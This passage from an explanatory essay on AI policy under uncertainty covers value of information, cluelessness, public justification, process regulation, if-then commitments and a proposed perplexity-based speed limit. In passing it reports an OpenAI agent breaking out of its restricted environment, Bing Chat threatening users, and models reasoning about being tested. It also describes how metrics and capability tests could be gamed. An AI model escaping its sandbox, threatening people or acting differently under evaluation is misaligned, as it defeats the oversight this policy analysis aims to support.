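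- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition is meant to exclude far-fetched threats, such as the mugger with magic powers. It is also the least controversial. According to Hopster, scholars who dispute almost everything else about the precautionary principle agree that it applies only to realistic possibilities. They still have to say what makes a possibility realistic, and for superintelligence the answer again depends on the evidence.

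The invented government does not meet Gardiner's conditions for a halt. It knows something about the probabilities, since it can rule out a risk of 60%. It also has an alternative, slowing down, whose worst outcome, valued at 35, may be bearable. Whether it cares about further gains depends on what AI would bring. A rich and healthy country might give up the gains easily, but a patient with an incurable disease would not. If slowing down could also end in extinction and the probabilities were much less clear, Gardiner's conditions would support a halt much more strongly.

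*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle captures what people mean by precaution. It proposes several precautionary practices from navigation instead, and denies that they form a scale from weak to strong. A ship's captain in fog may slow down, sound the horn and post a lookout, and it makes little sense to ask which of these is the strong form of caution. Similarly, a government can require security checks and incident reports while its advisers still disagree about whether to halt AI development.

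### When delay buys knowledge

The value of information is how much a decision-maker's expected loss would fall if they could learn something before choosing. Suppose the government puts the risk at 10%. Its best choice is to slow down, with an expected loss of 7.1. Before it commits itself, it can wait for an experiment that will give a warning 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 10% of the time if AI is safe. After a warning, the risk would rise to about 47% and the government would slow down. Without one, the risk would fall to about 2.4% and it would go ahead. Its expected loss would be

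0.1 × (0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.9 × (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0) = 5.16

The experiment is worth 7.1 − 5.16 = 1.94, so the government should wait for it if the loss from waiting is smaller than that. A perfect experiment would be worth 5.1.

Information has value only if it might change what someone does. Suppose the experiment gave a warning only 20% of the time if AI is dangerous and still 10% of the time if AI is safe. The estimated risk would become about 18% after a warning and 9% without one. The government would slow down in either case, so the result would have no value for this decision, though it would interest researchers.

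The good experiment has value even when advisers disagree about the probability. It is worth about 0.1 to an adviser who puts the risk at 1% and about 2.5 to one who puts it at 30%. They can't agree on whether to go ahead, but they can agree to run the experiment first if it is cheap and quick. They would still disagree about how long to wait for the results.

Waiting can also have option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Going ahead is so dangerous in the example because nobody can undo it. If the government could stop a dangerous system early, so that going ahead lost 30 instead of 100, going ahead would be better than slowing down at every probability, and companies could learn from releasing their systems. Much of the argument for slowing down therefore depends on the claim that the worst outcome is irreversible. Critics who think people could correct their mistakes along the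 way should reject that claim.

Isaac Levi's decision procedure, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a preference for keeping options open. A person first discards every option that is best under none of the probabilities in the set, then keeps the options that best preserve the remaining choices, and only then compares worst outcomes. The government in the invented example would discard the halt at the first step. It would then slow down, because slowing down leaves it free to go ahead later and has a worst outcome of 35, compared with 100 for going ahead. A government that compared worst outcomes first would halt.

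Delay does not always produce knowledge. Researchers may not use the time, or the useful evidence may appear only when someone builds a more capable system, which is why Bostrom would rather pause late than early. Delay can also remove options. People who die during the delay permanently lose their chance of a cure, and a country that slows down may be unable to regain its lead. These losses are serious, but unlike extinction, they usually leave other people alive to act on what they have learned.

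### Strategies that do acceptably in many futures

Some planners look for a strategy that works acceptably under many different assumptions, rather than the best strategy. In robust decision-making, which analysts at the RAND Corporation developed, they simulate a candidate strategy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the combinations in which it fails, change the strategy to deal with them, and simulate it again. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for droughts whose probability nobody can state.

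In the example, slowing down has its largest loss if AI is dangerous, so a planner would try to improve that case. Suppose the government slows down, also runs the good experiment, and commits in advance to halting after a warning. The average loss is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 35 = 23 if AI is dangerous, and 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 if it is safe. Leaving aside the cost of the experiment, the new strategy is nearly as good as a halt in the dangerous case and nearly as good as slowing down in the safe one. It is a much better compromise than any of the original three strategies, though it isn't the best in either case, and someone confident that the risk was 1% would still go ahead.

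Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI informally. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security might pass this test, because it also stops ordinary criminals. But requiring every policy to do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible is one-sided. Fire insurance is a bad purchase for a house that can't burn, and that is no reason for other homeowners to go without it. A robust policy must also do acceptably if the risk is high.

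People still have to decide what counts as acceptable. If the government rejects any strategy that could lose more than 25, only the halt qualifies among the original three. If it requires a result within 15 of the best possible in every case, only slowing down qualifies. Simulations also can't include possibilities that nobody has thought of.

### When nobody knows which way a measure pushes

All these methods assume that slowing down reduces the loss if AI is dangerous, but it might increase the loss. Suppose the careful companies slow down and a reckless one does not, so that the reckless company builds a dangerous system anyway. Slowing down would then lose 110 if AI is dangerous, which is worse than going ahead, and it would still lose 4 if AI is safe. No probability of danger could make it better than going ahead. At a risk of 30%, slowing down would change from the best of the three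 strategies to the worst. The halt, which the government had rejected, would become the choice under all three rules, because its worst loss, worst expected loss and largest regret would all be smaller than those of the other two strategies.

A more general form of this worry, called cluelessness, is that nobody knows whether any action does more good than harm in the end. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves discusses a version James Lenman put forward in 2000. If you help an old woman across the road, you slightly delay her, yourself and everyone either of you meets. Some of those people will conceive children that day, and even a few seconds' delay will probably change which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your help.

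These effects persist, and we can't expect them to cancel out exactly. If an action has n independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their total grows in proportion to the square root of n. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the woman will turn out better than not helping.

But we can still have reason to help. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. These possibilities cancel out in expected value, and the remaining difference, the woman's safe crossing, favors helping. Lenman objects that this depends on the principle of indifference, which gives contradictory answers when people divide the possibilities differently. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, since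 we rely on it whenever we assign an even chance of heads to a coin we know nothing about. The two stories about the dictator match in every detail, so the principle seems safe to use here.

Greaves identifies a harder problem, complex cluelessness, where the reasons on each side are not symmetrical and we have no agreed way to weigh them. A charity that gives out mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it also changes the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good. It might also lead a government to neglect its own health service. The arguments that the world has too many people rest on different considerations from the arguments that it has too few, so we cannot simply cancel one against the other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) denies that the simple and complex cases really differ, and concludes that the problem is worse than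 Greaves thought.

If AI policy is a case of this kind, what may a government do? Greaves compares three answers for people with credal sets. Applied to the original example, with a range of 1% to 30%, they come out as follows:

- If an option is permissible unless every probability favours the same alternative, the government may either go ahead or slow down.
- If an option is permissible only when no probability favours an alternative, the government may do nothing on the list, because some probability in the range counts against each strategy.
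- If an option is definitely permissible only when every probability makes it best, there is no fact about whether going ahead or slowing down is permissible.

Greaves thinks the last answer best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable. But choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make those decisions without being paralysed. Greaves leaves open whether the discomfort points to a deep problem or is something to get over.

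DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that summarises a longer series, draws a more radical conclusion from unawareness, the fact that we have thought of many outcomes only vaguely and of others not at all. The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer an action for its overall effects on everyone, we need some reason to expect that an ideally informed version of ourselves would give it the higher expected value.
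2. If we understand the possible effects too vaguely, we have no such reason.
3. We do understand them too vaguely, for any pair of actions.

Concern for everyone's good, across all of space and time, therefore never gives us a reason to prefer one action to another. Honesty and compassion can still guide people, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

An earlier post, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), applies this to research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are bad. DiGiovanni supposes that the research lowers the chance that rogue AI will settle space by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that benevolent humans will by 1 point. If the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 and the humans' future is worth 2, the research does good overall. If the humans' future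 is worth only 0.2, it does harm. In another version, the research makes AI companies complacent, which raises the chance of a rogue takeover by half a point instead of lowering it, and the effect again goes from good to bad.

DiGiovanni admits that these numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and says that this is the point, because nobody has better ones. Of the two versions, the one about complacency is more troubling for a government that puts its living citizens first, because complacency could kill them. Such a government does not need to compare futures in distant galaxies, since a rogue takeover would be a disaster for the people it serves.

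The natural reply is to ask how likely a policy is to backfire. Suppose the invented government puts the risk at 10%, and let q be the chance that slowing down would lose 110 instead of 35 if AI is dangerous. The expected loss from slowing down is then 7.1 + 7.5q, which is less than the 10 from going ahead if q is below about 39%. So the possibility of backfiring does not by itself reverse the choice. DiGiovanni would answer that we have no good way to narrow down q. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, we again cannot rank the two strategies. But a government can investigate a reckless competitor's behaviour, and perhaps change it by treaty, which it cannot do with the value of a galaxy.

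In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) rejects DiGiovanni's conclusion. Chappell grants that it is often extremely hard to tell what would be best, but says the claim that nobody could form a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated, is much stronger. Chappell argues that we can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad for the world, and that we should be more confident of this than that all three of DiGiovanni's premises are true. A commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell's guess over that of someone whose best guess is that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle such disputes, here or elsewhere in philosophy, and that people have to judge the arguments themselves.

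Chappell also borrows an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you can't rank a holiday in the mountains against one at the beach, and adding $20 to either doesn't settle the choice. Someone hides the tickets for the two holidays in separate bags and puts $20 in the bag on the right. You should take that bag, even though you know the $20 would no longer settle the choice once you saw the tickets. In the same way, Chappell thinks, the good effects we can see give us a reason to act even when other effects are hidden. This works for the bags because each ticket is equally likely to be in either one. It is less convincing for AI policy, where the hidden effects of slowing down may differ systematically from those of going ahead. DiGiovanni also denies that unknown effects cancel, because each new one we discover should change what we expect of the others.

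Chappell also suggests that good short-run effects make good long-run effects more likely, with many exceptions. This is plausible for saving a life but harder to apply to AI, since both sides can point to good short-run effects, such as earlier cures or fewer accidents.

Another reply is that we have only a vague idea of the consequences of everyday decisions too. DiGiovanni answers that vagueness matters only when it is so severe that the choice depends on how we arbitrarily fill in the details. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a response written as a story, a character argues that hypothetical cases make the most radical readings of DiGiovanni's thesis implausible. She adds that DiGiovanni never specifies who "we" refers to in the conclusion.

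Gathering more evidence may not help someone who accepts DiGiovanni's whole argument. On that view, a cautious plan to think for longer might be better than doing nothing, while a third option is neither better nor worse than either of them. That person would then have no reason to prefer the cautious plan to the third option. The same argument applies to going ahead, which also has unknown effects on everyone who will ever live, so cluelessness would defeat the case for either slowing down or going ahead as a way of improving the whole future. The government would have to choose on narrower grounds, such as its duty to protect the people now in its care. It could still compare losses to those people and look for ways its policy might backfire.

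## What evidence governments should need before they act

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% may change career because of it without having to justify the choice to anyone. But a government that bans a technology because of the same 5% forces the ban on people who think the figure is absurd. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on this difference. They don't mind if a company uses a forecast of AI catastrophe to make its own decisions, but they object when a state uses one to limit what other people may do. They think a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that "reasonable people can reject".

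Political philosophers use the term "public justification" for the requirement that officials give reasons that the people under a rule can examine for themselves. An expert's 10% estimate of existential risk meets this requirement only if the expert can explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor think explanation matters most when a policy places a heavy burden on people and the burden falls unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open models, which are AI systems that developers publish for anyone to download and modify. A small company would lose the model its product was built on, and could fairly ask why. For less burdensome measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they think it matters less whether every reasonable person finds the forecast convincing.

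In a note, Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting burden of evidence "asymmetric". People who want restrictions have to defend their risk estimates against the suspicion that the estimates are too high, but nobody has to show that the estimates are not too low. If anyone ever proposed restrictions because of a low estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the same scrutiny to whether it was too low.

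### Risks to people who have not agreed to them

If the pessimists are right, a company that trains ever more capable AI systems is like a man who keeps crates of fireworks in his kitchen on the ground floor of a block of flats, and everyone else lives upstairs. If the council makes him remove the fireworks, it limits his freedom because of an accident that may never happen. But the family upstairs never agreed to live above them, and nobody would ask the family to prove that the kitchen will explode. Reasonable people also reject the belief that the company's systems are safe enough.

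Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the council knows what happens when people store fireworks indoors, because fire brigades have records of it. The family can therefore give the man a reason that he can check. If naming a danger were enough, a nervous neighbour could stop him from keeping a piano. This is a good answer, but it no longer depends on who wants to restrict whom. It requires people who fear a harm to have public reasons for their fear. People who fear AI have some public reasons, such as the incidents of 2026, but these are weak. They could justify an inspection to a doubter much more easily than a halt.

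Officials should also have to explain a decision to let companies build AI, even though many people hold a state less responsible for what it permits than for what it does. People accept a state's authority partly because it protects them from one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor require a policy to do well if the risk is negligible, and one of their readers added that it should also do well if the risk is high. Few single measures meet both conditions. Better computer security would probably be far too little at a risk of 30%, and a halt would be a serious mistake if the risk were negligible. A package of rules can do better than either if it starts with light requirements and becomes stricter as evidence of danger accumulates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence, but this approach works only if the evidence arrives in time.

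### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems are improving rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 independent experts advised on the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

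Thresholds based on computing power show how a measure can become outdated. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold may stop covering some of the models it was meant for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a law with the same threshold would have been harder to change.

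Deciding when to act is harder for superintelligence than for ordinary harms. If a government acts too late against AI-assisted fraud, it can count the victims and write a better law, but conclusive data about extinction would come too late for anyone to use. The measures strong enough to prevent extinction would also do the most damage if they were mistaken and hard to repeal. Governments rarely wait for conclusive data, so the practical question is how much evidence each kind of measure needs.

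### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for more evidence

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to write and follow safety plans. Newsom said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence, and members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that evidence is indispensable, but that too high a standard of proof makes governments neglect some risks. They also argue that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation.

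In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside one from the 2024 letter about AI, with the topics removed, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay as its head of research and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

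The guessing game is less persuasive than it looks, because the claim that evidence is insufficient sounds the same whether it is true or false. It was false for tobacco in 1965, since the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier, from studies of large numbers of smokers, that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. Nobody has comparable data about superintelligence. The tobacco case shows that an industry can profit by demanding evidence that already exists, but it doesn't show that such evidence exists for AI. It still gives officials a reason to ask who gains from a delay and whether those people are withholding what they know.

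Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument about how people produce evidence on AI. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat, announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on what caused them, so outside researchers learned little from the faults. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudices remain.

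Other biases come from who does the research. One study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found values related to performance far more often than values related to ethics or users' rights. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

Casper and colleagues think that these biases lead policymakers to underestimate the harms. They are probably right about disclosure, but some biases lead policymakers to overestimate the harms. A company may gain from a reputation for building something frighteningly powerful, and a researcher who finds an alarming result will get more attention than one who finds nothing.

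The example most relevant to superintelligence is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. A good record can make people complacent about a disaster that has never happened. NASA had also received safety warnings but discounted them because of its earlier successes, so more evidence would not have helped.

### What the advocates of evidence want

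Casper and colleagues mainly criticized *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, including Narayanan. Bommasani's group wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues called the article's milestones unworkably vague. They also complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

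Bommasani and a larger group have since explained their position in more detail and listed their commercial ties. By evidence-based policy they mean that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They do not insist on one kind of evidence, since health policy relies on trials and observational data while economic policy also uses theoretical forecasts. They acknowledge that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies exploited uncertainty to avoid regulation. Their main proposals are:

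- Governments should encourage developers to test models before release, with outside help, and to explain the conditions of the tests.
- Governments should require large AI companies to tell officials and the public more about their safety practices.
- Officials should monitor the harm that models do after release, through reporting systems like those for cyberattacks.
- The law should protect researchers who test models in good faith, since they now risk losing their accounts or being sued.
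- Governments should strengthen defences outside AI, for example at companies that sell biological materials.
- Governments should help experts to establish what they agree on.

Bommasani's group also wants policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools. This is useful for biological weapons, because researchers can compare what people achieve with a chatbot and with a search engine. It helps much less with loss of control. Search engines don't resist being switched off, so nearly all of that risk is marginal, and someone still has to estimate it.

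### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. A government that does not know whether an ingredient is harmful may have good reason to postpone a ban. But not knowing is also a reason to require the label now, because the label produces information.

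Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules for AI. Developers would have to register their most capable systems, document how they would shut them down, commission independent risk assessments and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 rules and the United States had fully adopted one.

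These rules need legal force because companies may otherwise prefer not to know about dangers. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write dangers down, since an opposing lawyer could later use the document in court. A company that avoids learning about dangers resembles Clifford's shipowner, who avoided inspecting his ship. A legal duty to investigate and record dangers means that companies no longer benefit from not knowing about them.

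The two groups therefore agree on most of what governments should do first. Both want testing, disclosure, monitoring after release and protection for people who report problems. Both would also ask for more evidence before a ban than before a reporting rule, though Casper and colleagues do not think a lack of evidence always settles the matter. They differ mainly over tests before release, which Bommasani's group would encourage and Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from many countries, similarly asks policymakers to set up reporting systems for the leading developers.

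Process rules also do well by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of public justification, because the reason for them is that nobody knows how dangerous these systems are. Anyone sceptical about forecasts has particular reason to accept this.

Casper and colleagues take the drawbacks of a badly set threshold too lightly. They consider the main one to be unnecessary paperwork for a few companies. But a threshold can also be too high, or become too high as training grows more efficient, and officials may then believe they are monitoring frontier models when they are not.

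Disclosure can also give away secrets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But when METR assessed the company in October 2026, Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential details. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material, but the public could not check its reasoning.

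People accept a similar arrangement for medicines, where a regulator reads confidential files and the public trusts its verdict. But a medicines regulator has a legal right to see the files and can refuse a licence, whereas an evaluator invited by an AI company has neither power.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

A government can collect reports for years without acting on them. One remedy is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specific measure if a specific thing is observed. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gives an example from Holden Karnofsky. If a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to prevent even a determined user from getting such advice from it, and store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

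Such a commitment lets people cooperate without first agreeing on a probability. A sceptic who thinks no model will reach the trigger expects to give up almost nothing, while a pessimist who expects a model to reach it next year gets a protection that would otherwise take much longer to negotiate. The Transformer article warns that if legislators start work only after a model has reached the trigger, a law might take another two years.

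Supporters of these commitments disagree about who should write and enforce them. Companies could make them voluntarily, and 16 signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Governments could also write them. The Transformer article recommends a middle course, in which the law requires companies to write and keep commitments but does not dictate their content, because nobody yet knows enough about which abilities are dangerous. This is sensible while knowledge is poor, but it lets a company choose a trigger it does not expect to reach.

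A request for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, points out that the approach depends on accurate tests. Suppose a test catches a dangerous system 80% of the time, and a company may adjust the system slightly and try again until it passes. If the results are independent, the chance that a system which is still dangerous passes at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

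A rule that counts every attempt would prevent this if inspectors knew about all of them. The system's behavior may also undermine the test, since some models' reasoning already includes the possibility that they are being tested. And it may be unclear whether a model has reached the trigger, as with the early-warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed.

The worst case is that no warning appears. Committing to act only on signs of danger means treating their absence as a sign of safety, which is reasonable only if a dangerous system would probably have shown some. An alternative is to let a developer continue only after it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. That protects people from hidden dangers, but it moves the burden of proof back to the developer, and sceptics will ask what evidence could ever meet it.

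### A speed limit for AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a commitment of this reversed kind. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use a shared measure of progress to inform safety standards. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

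Pachocki favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

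Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that loss ignores whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures he used for several OpenAI models:

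| Models | Loss | Score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly compares GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal although their scores differed by 22 points.

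Kaplan's second problem is that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give no probability to any text containing a Z.

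A subtler trick would be harder to notice. Suppose one word makes up a thousandth of all text, and a developer cuts the probability that its model gives to that word by a factor of 10⁴⁰. The perplexity is then multiplied by

(10⁴⁰)^(1/1,000) = 10^0.04 ≈ 1.10

The model appears about 10% worse at predicting text, though it has lost only one word. Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors who could read the training code and data would catch crude tricks. They are less sure about changes made in good faith, such as a new training method that happens to worsen perplexity.

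Third, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

Pachocki himself had listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty, so Larsen and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. They argued that an incomplete limit is better than none, and that developers could add other limits later. This answers Kaplan's first problem but not the third. If a limit moves effort from a safer kind of training to a more dangerous one, it could do more harm than good. Evidence could settle how much effort would move and how much more dangerous the other kind of training would be.

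Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers would keep finding better training methods, which a company could use all at once if the limit ended, or a competitor could steal. They still favour the proposal, because an overhang is harmful overall only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. They would also like to restrict research on new training methods. That would intrude much more on what scientists may do and would need a correspondingly stronger public justification.

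Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they also give companies more to argue about when the results conflict. A workable rule would therefore have to state in advance which result counts.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both already slowed down without a shared rule. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its restricted environment, and that in September the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic did not wait for an incident before delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to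 improve later ones. Companies that restrict themselves do not owe the public the kind of justification that a state does. But competitors can take advantage of a voluntary pause, and Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty for violations.

Governments that adopted such a limit could defend it without estimating the probability of extinction, by arguing that companies should not build more capable systems while people cannot monitor existing ones. Inspectors can test whether people can monitor them, and doubters can ask to see the tests. Governments would still have to explain why poor monitoring is dangerous enough to justify the restriction, but this is easier to debate than a probability of extinction.

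Governments would also need their own source of information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November. The first three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees; the fourth is a speed limit. A legislature could pass the first three while its members disagreed about the fourth. Without those three, it would have to get its information from the companies it wanted to limit, which supplied all the loss figures in the exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan.
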